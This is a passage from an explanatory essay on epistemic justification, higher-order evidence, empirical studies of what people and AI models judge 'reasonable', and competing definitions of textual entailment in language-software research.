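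Whiting replies that people can be guided by evidence of what makes something permissible. Suppose Marcie recognises from Sherman's symptoms that he needs life-saving medicine, and gives it to him. His need makes this right, and the symptoms are only evidence of the need. Marcie is still guided in the relevant sense, and so is Patty.

McHugh and Way also argue that if truth is a reason for belief, it is a much stronger reason than the wet streets. Patty would then be like a pianist who has promised to play but plays only because he enjoys it. Whiting answers that the pianist cares too little about his promise, whereas Patty cares about the truth, which is the only thing at stake.

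These replies work when there is some sign of the relevant fact. In Whiting's own example, Sally has no such sign. Franklin asks her for a peanut and assures her that he has no allergies, although a peanut would send him into shock. A norm against giving people food that will harm them can't guide Sally here.

But the demand that a norm guide everyone it applies to is also a problem for perspectivists. "Believe only what your evidence supports" can't guide Nina when she mistakes a fallacy for a good argument. We could replace it with "Believe what seems to you to be supported", but Lasonen-Aarnio points out that people can also be wrong about how things seem to them. If every norm had to meet this demand, we might have none left. It seems better to treat some norms as ideals and others as advice, as Steinberger does for logic.

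### Justified, or only blameless?

An objectivist can say that Nina has an excuse for her belief but no justification, much as Sally has an excuse for handing over the peanut. Littlejohn separates the part of ethics that deals with credit and blame from the part that deals with what people may do, and thinks that subjectivists put too much weight on the first.

However, "blameless" is too broad a description of Nina. Suppose a man believes his neighbours are spies because someone secretly drugged him. We wouldn't blame him for this belief, but we wouldn't call it sensible either. Nina, by contrast, listened to a qualified teacher and followed the argument as well as she could. An objectivist who excuses both still needs a way to say that she reasoned well and he did not.

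Someone who calls Nina justified also has to concede that, if she has told her friends to bet on tails, she should withdraw the advice once she discovers her mistake. A statistician who heard her reasoning would say that the five heads give her no reason to expect tails. This correction would make little sense if "a reason" meant only an apparent one.

Nothing supports Nina's belief, but it is arguably sensible for her to hold it, and we should not blame her for it. Calling her "justified" adds little to these three claims unless we say which one we mean. Whiting thinks that a real dispute remains about which sense of "ought" people use when they ask themselves what to do or believe. Nina would give the same answer to "What does my evidence support?" and "What does it seem to support?", so we can't tell from her deliberation alone which question she was asking.

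### Knowing something unreasonably

Lasonen Aarnio's main example is Suzy, who looks at a red object in ordinary light and so knows that it is red. A trustworthy authority then tells her, wrongly, that the lighting is red and would make the object look red whatever its colour. Suzy stubbornly keeps her belief. Most philosophers think that she no longer knows that the object is red, but Lasonen Aarnio argues that she may still know it.

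The argument uses the idea that knowledge is belief that is *safe* from error, meaning the person couldn't easily have held a similar belief that was false. Suzy's belief was safe when she formed it, because the lighting was normal and she could see the object clearly. Refusing to listen to the authority doesn't make it easier for the belief to be false.

Suzy is still unreasonable, because her stubbornness is a bad habit. If nine out of ten such warnings are correct, someone who ignores them all will usually be relying on sight when they can't identify the colour by looking.

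Lasonen Aarnio therefore distinguishes a good method from a good method to *adopt*. The method "Believe what you see to be true, even if you have evidence that your senses are misleading you" never produces a false belief, since nobody can see that an object is red unless it is red. But people who try to follow it will also believe what they only *seem* to see. Reasonable people adopt habits that lead to knowledge in a wide range of normal situations, and trying to follow this method isn't such a habit.

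According to Lasonen Aarnio, most of us think Suzy has lost her knowledge because we treat unreasonableness as a sign that someone lacks knowledge. We do this because reasonable habits are usually what give people knowledge. Philosophers who think knowledge has to come from a reliable ability can reject this explanation. She replies that even they allow some help from circumstances, since an archer's long shot can be skilful even if it needed a gust of wind to reach the target. They could answer that the archer at least shot well, whereas Suzy ignored good evidence.

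If Lasonen Aarnio is right, a belief can be knowledge without being reasonable for the person who holds it. On Littlejohn's view, such a belief would also be justified. Suzy's evidence may still support her belief that the object is red, depending on what we count as evidence. If we count only the look of the object and the warning, the warning weakens the support. But some philosophers count everything a person knows as evidence. On that view, if Suzy knows that the object is red, her evidence includes that fact and so entails her belief.

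### A pilot short of oxygen

*Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how well someone is reasoning, or about what their other evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of Aisha, who is flying a small unpressurised plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps make one answer 99% likely, but she has to calculate which. She correctly works out that she has enough fuel. Then she notices that she is flying high enough for lack of oxygen to affect her thinking, which can happen even when a pilot feels clear-headed. Pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

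The gauges and maps support "There is enough fuel" as strongly as before. Someone on the ground with the same readings would have no reason to change their answer if they learned Aisha's altitude. The warning about red lighting, by contrast, would give anyone looking at Suzy's object a reason to doubt its colour.

From Aisha's standpoint, though, it is no longer reasonable to be 99% confident. If her calculation is right, her evidence makes it 99% likely that she has enough fuel, and if it is wrong, only 1% likely. If she has no other information about the fuel, her confidence should be

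0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

If pilots at this altitude were right 80% of the time, it would be about 79%. Both figures require Aisha to set aside the details of her calculation. Otherwise she could argue that lack of oxygen can't have affected her, because her evidence supports having enough fuel and she reached that conclusion. In *Lucky to Be Rational*, Elga says the pilot would be unreasonable to stay confident even if she had calculated flawlessly.

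The conflict is sharper when the evidence entails the conclusion. In a version from Christensen, Aisha's reliable co-pilot tells her that exactly one of Karla and Kayla was born in May, and that either Kayla was born in May or both Layla and Lola were. Aisha concludes that if Karla was born in May, so was Layla. She is right, because if Karla was, then Kayla wasn't, so Layla and Lola must have been. Then she learns that she may be short of oxygen. The co-pilot, who is an expert logician and is wearing an oxygen mask, wrongly tells her that the conclusion doesn't follow.

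Aisha is extremely confident of both claims about the birthdays, so to be coherent she must be almost as confident of the conclusion. But Christensen thinks the most rational response is to become much less confident of it. If he is right, the most reasonable attitude available to her breaks the rules of probability.

Williamson's *Epistemological Ambivalence* gives a case that involves no danger to the brain. A mathematician has a valid proof of a surprising theorem, but several distinguished colleagues tell her that it contains a subtle fallacy. She can't quite follow their explanations, which are mistaken. Her proof establishes the theorem, yet she has good reason to worry that she is under an illusion.

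Philosophers disagree about what people in such situations should believe. The encyclopedia describes several responses:

- *Steadfast* views tell Aisha to stay confident about both the fuel and her reasoning. This respects the support, but she would be taking a serious risk with any passengers on board.
- *Level-splitting* views tell her to stay confident that she has enough fuel while doubting that her evidence supports this. Sophie Horowitz objects that Aisha could then use her own answers from many such flights to build up an impressive record and conclude that lack of oxygen never affects her.
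- Some philosophers use two standards. Miriam Schoenfield compares the best plan to follow with the best plan to make. Someone who always runs late may do best to plan to leave at 10:00, even though leaving at 10:30 would be ideal. Horowitz replies that "Eat a sandwich before thinking hard" might also be a good plan to make, but isn't a rule about what evidence supports.
- Alex Worsnip separates responding correctly to evidence from having beliefs that fit together, and counts only the second as rationality. Christensen objects that a man who believes giant lizards run the world could then be perfectly rational, as long as he also believes that his evidence supports this.

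Christensen thinks every option leaves something wrong with Aisha's beliefs, although losing confidence is the least bad, and he calls this a dilemma. *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas* argues that conflicts between norms are common but real dilemmas are rare. The disagreement is partly about words, because Christensen uses "dilemma" even when one option is best. But he also thinks being illogical is a flaw in Aisha's beliefs even when it is the best she can do. Someone who uses "rational" only for what is sensible from her standpoint would say she has made no mistake, though the entailment holds whatever she believes.

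The problem arises even for a perfect reasoner. Christensen (2010) argues in *Higher-Order Evidence* that someone with flawless logic could still get strong but misleading evidence that a drug had distorted her thinking, and that she couldn't rationally ignore it. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, likewise argues that ideal rationality doesn't require certainty about every logical fact.

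The problem also arises in ordinary situations. Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, imagine that you see wood shavings on the floor of Roger's office but aren't sure how strongly they support the claim that he carves there. Learning that they support it strongly would make you more confident that he does. Support runs in both directions, so learning that he does carve there should make you more confident that the shavings were strong evidence. We can therefore learn something about what our evidence supported from ordinary facts about the world, so we can't neatly separate evidence about the world from evidence about our reasoning.

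If Aisha puts on an oxygen mask, waits for her head to clear and gets the same answer, she can go back to being 99% confident that she will reach Hawaii. She will have learned that she can trust her calculation, but nothing new about the fuel.

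## What do people, and AI models, judge to be reasonable?

Suppose that Aisha had trusted her first calculation, run short of fuel and injured a passenger in the landing. In an American court, jurors might have to decide whether she was negligent, which means taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in her situation. The law gives them little guidance on how to decide. A supermarket must clean up spills within a reasonable time, but no statute specifies how many minutes that is. Gardner (2015), in *The Many Faces of the Reasonable Person*, argues that the law can't be sensitive enough to particular cases without borrowing standards from outside, though courts are always tempted to turn these into rules of their own. Ordinary people's judgements about what is reasonable can therefore decide a case.

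Legal scholars disagree about how jurors should decide whether someone took reasonable care. Some think that reasonable care is the care people usually take. But in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, the court held that following common practice doesn't prove that care was reasonable, because a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device. Others think it is negligent to skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If a $50 repair would have removed a 1% chance of a $10,000 injury, the expected harm was $100, so on this view it was negligent not to make the repair. Still others appeal to fairness or virtue.

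### Between the average and the ideal

Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, asked 217 people about 13 quantities that matter in law. One group estimated the average amount, a second the ideal amount and a third the reasonable amount. A fourth group gave the "legally reasonable" amount after reading how jurors use the idea. The table shows the mean answers for some of the questions.

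| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Reasonable | Legally reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17.1 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 9.6 |
| Days to accept a contract | 14.7 | 10.5 | 12.2 | 11.6 |
| Hours' notice before a landlord enters | 28.1 | 35.5 | 32.4 | 30.9 |
| Interest rate on a loan (%) | 9.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Hours to think over a risky business offer | 17.8 | 32.3 | 35.5 | 33.3 |

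For 11 of the 13 quantities, the reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal, and the same was true of the legally reasonable amount. The business offer was one of the exceptions. Tobia found a similar pattern for everyday quantities. People even named a reasonable amount to cheat on one's taxes, about $336, between their average of $605 and their ideal of $136. Tobia concludes that "reasonable" expresses a *hybrid* standard, which depends on both what is common and what is good.

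These are averages over groups, so they don't show that any one person combines the two. If half of a group gave the average trial delay and the other half gave the ideal, their mean would be 12 weeks, even though nobody had combined them. The statistics are also weaker for people who gave the plain "reasonable" amount for the 13 legal quantities, because the ideal predicted their answers almost as well by itself as it did together with the average. Both clearly helped predict the answers of people who gave "legally reasonable" amounts.

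Tobia also notes that people can be wrong about what is typical. If they overestimate how long defendants usually wait for a trial, they may accept a longer delay as reasonable.

Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, in *The Nature of Reasonableness* (2025), repeated the experiment with 2,351 people in ten countries and 33 quantities. In nine of the countries, the median reasonable amount lay between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, for at least 85% of the quantities. In India it did so for only 30%, about what would be expected by chance. The questions may not have worked as intended there, because the Indian answers were odd in other ways too. For example, the ideal percentage of bullied schoolchildren was higher than the average.

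Counting ties as successes makes the pattern look stronger than it is. For example, the American medians for a landlord's notice were all 24 hours, which is little evidence that people blended the average with the ideal. When the researchers left out ties, the proportion of successes stayed above half everywhere except Lithuania, where it was 48.5%, and India, where it was zero.

The amounts varied a good deal. For the delay before a trial, the German medians were 20 weeks for the average, 6 for the reasonable amount and 4 for the ideal. The Lithuanian medians were 5, 4 and 3. So a five-week delay would be acceptable by the German figure and too long by the Lithuanian one, even if people in both countries think about reasonableness in the same way. The researchers recruited people differently in each country, so the figures are weak evidence about national attitudes, but they show how a shared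 concept can lead to different verdicts.

In *The meaning of 'reasonable'*, Baumgartner and Kneer (2023) challenged the hybrid account by studying how people use the word. They trained a program to classify an adjective by whether the adjectives joined to it, with words such as "and", are positive or negative. Tobia and colleagues report that, in a collection of Reddit comments, the program classed 53% of the uses of "reasonable" as evaluative, like "good" or "cruel", and 17% as purely descriptive, like "yellow". The remaining 30% resembled "rainy", which describes the weather but often suggests that it is bad.

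Baumgartner and Kneer take this to favour the view that "reasonable" is about what is good, at least given how they define the hybrid view. But a word can evaluate and describe at once. Calling someone brave praises them for facing danger, and "reasonable" could likewise express approval while applying a standard that takes account of what most people do. The program classed "careful", "ordinary" and "prudent" as descriptive. Judges often use these words interchangeably with "reasonable" when they instruct juries, so jurors may hear two different standards in a single instruction.

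### Custom, cost and what happened next

Tobia and colleagues describe an experiment by Christopher Jaeger in which 99 Americans read about accidents and decided whether the defendant had been negligent. Jaeger told some of them that 90% of people in the defendant's position would have taken a certain precaution, and told the others that only 10% would have. He also varied whether the precaution was worth its cost. What other people would have done affected the verdicts, but the cost information made no difference.

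The instructions may have encouraged this result, because they defined negligence as a lack of "ordinary care". People can also learn to judge differently. When Jaeger tested his materials on a small class of law and economics students, nearly all applied the cost test. Law professors in general are less keen on it. In a survey of more than 600, about 84% thought legal judgements of reasonableness should take account of what is customary, 70% what is good or fair, and only 40% what is efficient.

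The outcome of a decision also affects whether people call it reasonable. *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus* (Kneer, 2022) found, in experiments with 579 people, that they judged the same decision more reasonable when it turned out well than when it turned out badly, even though the situation and what the decision-maker knew were the same. Susan and Gary LaBine found something similar in 1996, when they asked mock jurors about therapists who had to judge how dangerous a patient was. The therapist was called negligent by 24% of the jurors who learned that the patient later became violent, compared with 6% of those who learned that there had been no violence.

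The therapists had the same evidence in both versions, and it supported a prediction of violence to the same degree. Jurors have a partial defence, because learning the outcome gives them some evidence of how strong the warning signs were, as with Hedden and Dorst's wood shavings. But this can't justify blaming a therapist for an outcome that the signs actually made unlikely.

Kneer argues that outcomes affect judgements of reasonableness because they are part of what people ordinarily mean by "reasonable", not because of bias. If so, the law is mistaken about how jurors understand the word, since it assumes that reasonableness doesn't depend on results outside a person's control. Kneer's conference abstract *The outcome-sensitivity of "reasonable"*, which reports data from more than 7,400 people in the United States, Japan and Germany, leaves open whether the effect comes from the word's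 meaning or from bias. Tobia (2026) argues in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* that if we removed such biases, the concept left would still be a standard between the usual and the ideal. Whoever is right, people's verdicts can change after all the evidence for a decision is in, even though the support that evidence gave the decision stays the same.

### Fairness and the reasonable person

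Philosophers often use "rational" and "reasonable" interchangeably, but most other people seem not to. Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020), in *Folk standards of sound judgment*, asked people for the first three words that came to mind about someone who behaves rationally or reasonably. People described both as thoughtful and intelligent, but they more often called the rational person logical and unemotional, and the reasonable person honest, kind or fair.

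The difference also appeared in games with money. In one game, a player decides how much of $10 to share with a stranger, who has to accept the offer. Participants expected a reasonable player to share more than a rational one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Of 387 participants, 303 expected a reasonable person to cooperate, and 190 expected a rational person to do so. People tended to prefer a rational agent to represent them in a game or negotiation, and a reasonable one to represent the other side.

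"Reasonable" doesn't just mean "kind", though, since participants thought it reasonable but not kind to stop cooperating with a player who had betrayed them. Grossmann and colleagues also found the difference in expected sharing among street merchants and villagers in Pakistan, but it was weak among bank employees there.

Writers of news articles were more likely to put "the" before phrases such as "rational thing to do" and "a" before phrases such as "reasonable decision". Grossmann and colleagues infer that people think of rationality as picking out one right choice, and of reasonableness as allowing several. This doesn't establish permissivism about evidence, the view that a body of evidence can allow more than one attitude, because the phrases are mostly about what to do and we can't learn what evidence allows from the grammar of "reasonable decision".

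These associations matter when people rate AI answers. Someone who takes "reasonable" to mean "fair and moderate" could give an answer a good rating for its balanced tone, even if its evidence does not support its conclusion.

Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg (2026), in *How to make a reasonable person*, studied how people imagine the law's "reasonable person". Participants read 11 invented cases. In one of them, Nadia's husband, who has been jailed for beating her, comes home drunk, threatens to kill her and starts hitting her. She shoots him with his revolver. The researchers listed 15 features of each defendant, including age, hair colour, personality and what the defendant did. In one experiment, 150 people rated how relevant and how normal the features were, and how much control the defendant had over them. In another, some participants chose the features that a reasonable person in the same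 situation would share, and others chose those that such a person would not have.

To picture the reasonable person, people mostly started with the defendant and corrected a few things. They kept 59% of the defendant's features and changed only 6%, and 95% of the changed features were actions. They tended to keep normal features and change abnormal ones that the defendant could control. In Nadia's case, the main change was that a reasonable person would have sought help after an earlier hospital visit with bruises. Many features were neither kept nor changed, so people may not picture a complete person.

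Participants disagreed much more about which personal features the standard *should* include. Another group rated whether jurors ought to imagine, for example, a reasonable woman, a reasonable timid person or just a reasonable person. "Just a reasonable person" averaged 68 out of 100. Versions with a demographic feature averaged 55 and versions with a personality trait averaged 52, but many individual ratings were close to 0 or 100. Two jurors could therefore agree on every fact about Nadia and still reach different verdicts because they disagree about how much of her standpoint to include.

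### Do AI models give the same answers?

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put Tobia's 13 questions and 12 new ones to 500 people and 26 AI models from six companies. About half of the people gave reasonable amounts and the rest gave ideal ones. The researchers asked each model for the reasonable amount 20 times per question. These are some of the median answers:

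| Reasonable amount | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes for a traffic stop | 12 | 15 |
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Days the government can detain an immigrant for removal | 10 | 90 |
| Percentage of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15 | 5 |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee from joining a competitor | 6 | 12 |

The distributions of answers differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions. The exceptions were the questions about how long a building project may overrun and how many inappropriate comments a colleague can make before someone should report them. The models usually agreed with one another more than people did. Almost all of them gave 24 hours for a landlord's notice, as if there were a fixed rule. On detention, however, the models' answers varied more than people's.

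Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly track human judgement, and say that no typical answer is wildly different. That is fair for traffic stops but hard to accept for detention, where the models' median is nine times the human median. Patel and colleagues also suspect that the models favour governments and companies, but call this preliminary because they didn't design the questions to test it.

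A simpler explanation for some of the answers may be that the models recalled statutes. US law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a removal order becomes final, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. Patel and colleagues think the models are unlikely to have met the answers in their training data, but these two numbers appear in statutes. Since the question was about what is *legally* reasonable, a model that recalled the statute may have given a better answer than the typical person, even though it matched people's answers less well.

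The models' answers were also slightly more similar to those of men, white people, older people and graduates than to those of other participants. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity was 0.706 for graduates and 0.687 for people with less education. The researchers calculated these averages from simulated sets of answers drawn repeatedly from the same data, so the high statistical significance they report doesn't mean a new sample of people would show the same differences.

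Some of the other significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence, because they count 20 answers from one model as if they came from 20 separate people. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and the researchers told them to answer without reasoning. Newer models that reason first may answer differently.

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three published experiments with nearly 10,000 simulated judgements to test whether the same factors affect models' judgements as people's. A model accessed through a developer interface starts each session with no memory of the others. Arbel could therefore give different versions of a story to different sessions, as an experimenter gives them to different people, without the model adjusting its answers to be consistent across versions.

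In negligence cases, the models gave more weight to what others do than to costs and benefits, as Jaeger's participants had. In cases about consent, they judged that a lie about the basic nature of a transaction undermines consent more than a lie about some other detail, even when that detail matters more to the person deceived. Like ordinary consumers, they judged hidden fees in a contract to be more enforceable than fair. But the models were better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters, exaggerating some effects and understating others. So a model might help a lawyer find out whether jurors will care about common practice, but still be a poor guide to how many days of detention they would accept.

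### Agreement and correctness

Almost all of these experiments are about conduct or amounts, not about whether stated evidence supports a claim. People can call a ten-week delay reasonable without making a judgement about evidence.

The question closest to being about evidential support is how likely a company found liable for pollution is to pollute again. Tobia's participants put the average likelihood at 54%, the ideal at 32% and the reasonable at 41%. If "reasonable" here meant "supported by the evidence", the ideal should not have affected the answer, since wanting companies to reform is no reason to expect that they will. Perhaps people took the question to be about how much repeat pollution a society should tolerate. The group asked for the "legally reasonable" likelihood said 58%, which is above both the average and the ideal, so people may not have understood the question in the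 same way.

Arbel suggests that courts could consult models, as they consult dictionaries, to find out how ordinary people understand something. This would help more with some questions than others. In *Leonard v. Pepsico*, a man tried to claim a fighter jet that a television advert had offered for Pepsi points, and the judge decided that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously. Evidence of how viewers understood the advert bears directly on that question, and a model that predicts their reactions could supply some. Evidence of common opinion counts for less in a case like that of the tugboats, because a whole trade can be wrong about which precautions it needs.

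Common opinion is no guide to the right answer on a question like the one about the screening test. A model that gave the most common answer among the doctors and students would match people well and still be badly wrong.

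## Should "follows from" be defined by what a reader would infer?

Long before chatbots became popular, researchers who build language software had to choose between common opinion and correctness when defining "follows from". Suppose someone asks a search program whether John bought a book, and one of its documents contains the sentence "John bought a novel yesterday". The program should recognise that this answers the question. To test such programs, researchers collect pairs of a text and a *hypothesis*, and record whether each hypothesis follows from its text. They call the task *recognising textual entailment* or *natural language inference*.

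Linguists traditionally require strict entailment for one sentence to follow from another. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) describes FraCaS, a test of about 350 items that linguists wrote by hand in the 1990s. In one item, the premise is that the inhabitants of Cambridge voted for a Labour MP, and the question is whether every inhabitant did, to which the correct answer is "unknown".

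The RTE challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2005, used a looser standard. Ido Dagan and colleagues proposed that a text T entails a hypothesis H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most probably true". Readers could use common knowledge, such as the fact that a country's capital is in that country. The people who labelled the pairs were told to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain.

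*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) recounts that Annie Zaenen and colleagues wanted a more precise definition of "follows from" than what a reader would infer. Theirs would limit the use of world knowledge and separate entailments from hints. Christopher Manning replied that the task should feel natural to untrained people. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) quotes his proposal that the standard should be what a human "would be happy to infer". He wanted careful, moderately well-informed people to judge the items, but not specialists in meaning. The field never formally settled the dispute, but most of the large datasets created later used Manning's approach.

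### Definitions from logic

*Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), by the philosopher Daniel Korman, Mack and colleagues, examines whether logic could supply a better definition. It starts with *material implication*, which holds unless the text is true and the hypothesis false. By this definition, "Albany is the capital of New York" entails "Austin is the capital of Texas" because both are true, and a false text entails every hypothesis.

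Strict implication, which is entailment in the usual sense, avoids this result because Texas could have had a different capital. But a contradictory text still entails everything, and every text entails "El Paso is the capital of Texas or it isn't".

Under relevant implication, the deduction must also use the premises, much as relevance logicians require. Korman and colleagues object that a few axioms can relevantly imply a theorem whose proof takes a hundred difficult steps. Suppose someone searches the web to find out whether every non-prime whole number above 1 is a unique product of primes. A page that lists only the axioms of set theory would be useless to them, although the answer follows from those axioms.

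Defining entailment by what a reader must believe is too demanding. On this definition, a text entails a hypothesis when nobody could believe the text without believing the hypothesis, but someone who thinks Paris is in Italy can believe that there are Algerians in Paris without believing that there are Algerians in France. The definition may also be too lenient. If nobody can believe that something is green and nothing is green, then this contradiction entails that El Paso is the capital of Texas. Also requiring relevant implication would exclude the claim about El Paso, but the inference from Paris to France would still fail the definition.

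### What readers would infer

The definition by Dagan and colleagues handles all these cases. Readers know that Paris is in France, they draw no conclusions about Texas from unrelated sentences, and they can't infer the theorem from the axioms. The definition also covers what a writer implies without stating. "Most of the passengers in the crash survived" would be true if everyone had survived, but readers infer that some died, because otherwise the writer would have said "all".

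This standard sometimes excludes logically valid inferences. If 30 people died in a train accident, then 27 people did. But the guidelines for a later RTE challenge did not count "27 people died in a train accident" as following from a report of 30 deaths, presumably because readers take "27" to mean exactly 27.

Korman and colleagues accept the general approach but revise the definition in response to five cases:

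| Text | Hypothesis | Problem | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lions are dangerous" | "I am reading something right now" | Readers would infer this from the fact that they are reading | They must infer it from the text |
| "All your base are belong to us" | "The author is not a native English speaker" | Readers would infer this from the grammar | They must infer it from what the text states |
| "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" | "Charles does not have ablutophobia", an extreme fear of bathing | Almost no reader would think of this | They need only be *justified* in inferring it |
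| "John entered a million-ticket raffle" | "John lost the raffle" | Readers are justified in inferring that he *probably* lost | They must be justified in inferring that he lost |
| "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" | "FeSO4·7H2O is green" | Chemists know that these are the same substance, but most people don't | The definition must specify a group of readers |

In the final version, a text textually entails a hypothesis relative to a group if a typical member who read the text would be justified in inferring what the hypothesis states from what the text states. We can infer something without believing it, as when we infer "The moon is made of cheese" from "The moon is made of green cheese" while knowing that both are false. The definition therefore preserves Harman's distinction between what follows and what to believe.

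### Does "justified" bring back an objective standard?

Changing "would infer" to "would be justified in inferring" affects more than the example of Charles's bath. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call relying on annotators "entailment by democracy". They think it is a reasonable way to study how people use language, but not to decide whether an inference is correct, since psychologists have documented many errors that most people make. Suppose a text says that a fair coin has landed heads five times in a row, and typical readers infer that the next toss will probably land tails. Under Dagan and colleagues' definition, that conclusion follows from the text. Korman's definition allows us to say that typical readers are wrong, because they may not be justified in inferring it.

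Whether they are justified depends on what "justified" means. Korman and colleagues explain that a person is justified in making an inference when it is reasonable for her to make it, given what she knows. So their definition of "follows" relies on "reasonable", which has the two senses we wanted to separate. If a justified inference needs real support, the definition sets an objective standard, but only because it takes the notion of support for granted. If the inference only has to be sensible from the reader's standpoint, the conclusion about tails could follow for a class of students who, like Nina, have heard a respected lecturer argue for it.

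Korman and colleagues seem to have the reader's standpoint in mind when they discuss the difficult theorem. They distinguish between there being a justification and a person having one. If every news channel has reported that Smith was guilty, there is a justification for believing it, but someone who hasn't seen the news doesn't have that justification. Similarly, the proof justifies inferring the theorem from the axioms, but typical readers don't have the proof. So, unlike strict entailment, textual entailment can hold between each line of a long proof and the next without holding between the axioms and the theorem.

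A definition based on what a reader would infer relies on the reader to supply background knowledge and to limit how many steps an inference can take. We can list the background knowledge instead. For example, "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" and "Tauranga is in New Zealand" together entail that Phil Rudd is from New Zealand, regardless of who knows where Tauranga is. A search program for New Zealanders and one for other users could then use the same notion of entailment with different background assumptions. A list of assumptions can't replace the limit on steps, however. That limit makes sense for a search program, whose users want answers they can recognise, but it has no bearing on whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

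If John holds one of a million raffle tickets and only one ticket wins, the probability that he lost is 99.9999%. Most of the inferences that annotators accept are less safe than that, including the inference that some passengers died in the crash. Yet Korman and colleagues say that there is still no good reason to think John isn't the winner. Anyone who agrees with them has to hold that sufficient support is something other than a high enough probability.

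*About Norms and Causes* suggests another way to understand "justified". A driver reports, "I was driving on Main Street when the truck before me braked suddenly." Readers infer that the truck was going the same way, close by, with no vehicle in between. The report doesn't strictly entail any of this, but a driver who knew it was false should have said so. On this account, readers are justified because writers have obligations to them. The inference is then objective in a thin sense, like an offside decision, which is right or wrong under rules that people made.

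### Text as a partial view of events

Michael (2009), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tried to define textual entailment without relying on readers' opinions. When a reporter witnesses a bank robbery and writes an article about it, the article leaves things out, and its readers try to reconstruct what happened. For Michael, they succeed to the extent that their conclusions match the actual robbery.

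The formal version describes every event by a fixed list of yes-or-no facts. An article gives each fact as "yes", "no" or "not stated". One of Michael's examples is the rule that a robbery succeeds if and only if the robber has a gun and an accomplice waits outside. Suppose a robbery met both conditions and succeeded, but the article mentions only the gun and the accomplice. Applying the rule would correctly supply the missing fact. Michael calls a set of rules *sound* if it rarely gives wrong answers and *complete* if it rarely leaves gaps. Both are probabilities that depend on how often different kinds of events occur and on how authors turn events into text.

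We can sometimes test a rule without finding out what really happened. A rule conflicts with an article if it says "yes" where the article says "no", or the reverse. Assume that articles omit things but never state falsehoods. Michael cites a theorem that, for a given class of rules, there is a number η (eta) between 0 and 1 that reflects how misleading the omissions can be. If η is above zero, then

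a rule that conflicts with at most η × ε of articles is wrong about at most ε of events

For example, if η is 0.1, a rule that conflicts with at most 0.5% of articles is wrong about at most 5% of events. If η is zero, there is no guarantee. If newspapers report how a robbery ended only when it succeeded, the rule "Every robbery succeeds" will never conflict with an article, even if half of all robberies fail.

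Michael's approach therefore needs a settled list of facts and stable probabilities. Its results about learning from text also need authors who are honest and not too selective. Like Norton's facts about gems, these assumptions can make an inference objective without making it a matter of logic. We also have to choose which events to count, since a rule might work for robberies in one town and fail elsewhere. And a sentence like "The moon is made of green cheese" doesn't report an event, so an inference from it has nothing to match.

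A rule can also be sound when the article doesn't support its conclusion. If Austin is the capital of Texas throughout the period we are considering, a rule that adds this fact to every article about a robbery will never be wrong. Material implication has the same problem, because it lets a true conclusion follow from any premise. Michael's framework includes probabilities, though, so we could also require the article to support the conclusion.

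### When annotators disagree

The definitions by Dagan and colleagues and by Korman and colleagues both refer to a typical reader. If readers fall into two camps, there may be no typical reader. Dataset builders usually resolved disagreement by majority vote or averaging, which makes sense if people are making random errors around a single right answer.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this assumption in 2019. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 people to rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several if the ratings seemed to form separate groups. If disagreement were only noise, the extra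 curves should not have helped predict the ten ratings set aside.

For most pairs, people's ratings centered on one answer. But for about 20%, the model found a second group with more than a fifth of the total weight. The models with several curves generally predicted the remaining ratings at least as well as the single curve. People disagreed, for instance, about whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully, and whether someone who "confesses that" something happened must be telling the truth.

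Pavlick and Kwiatkowski expected more context to reduce disagreement, but in a separate experiment it increased disagreement. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people compared single words, 0.41 for whole sentences and 0.56 when they also read a paragraph. Longer texts take more effort, so some of the increase may come from tired or careless raters. The evidence for separate groups grew from words to sentences but not from sentences to paragraphs.

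These results show that some disagreements last, but not that both sides are right. People who understand "swat" differently are judging different claims, whereas people who expect a coin to land tails after five heads could be a lasting group who all make the same mistake.

ChaosNLI, a dataset released in 2020, has 100 human labels for each of more than 4,500 items. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) used it in *Lost in Inference* to examine 40 supposed errors by Llama 3.1 405B, then a leading open model. All 40 involved some ambiguity. In one case, 31 of the 100 people had chosen the model's "wrong" answer. Larger models' probabilities were closer to the spread of human labels than smaller models' were, but the labels from two groups of people still matched each other much more closely than any model's probabilities matched human labels.

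### Datasets and evaluations in 2025 and 2026

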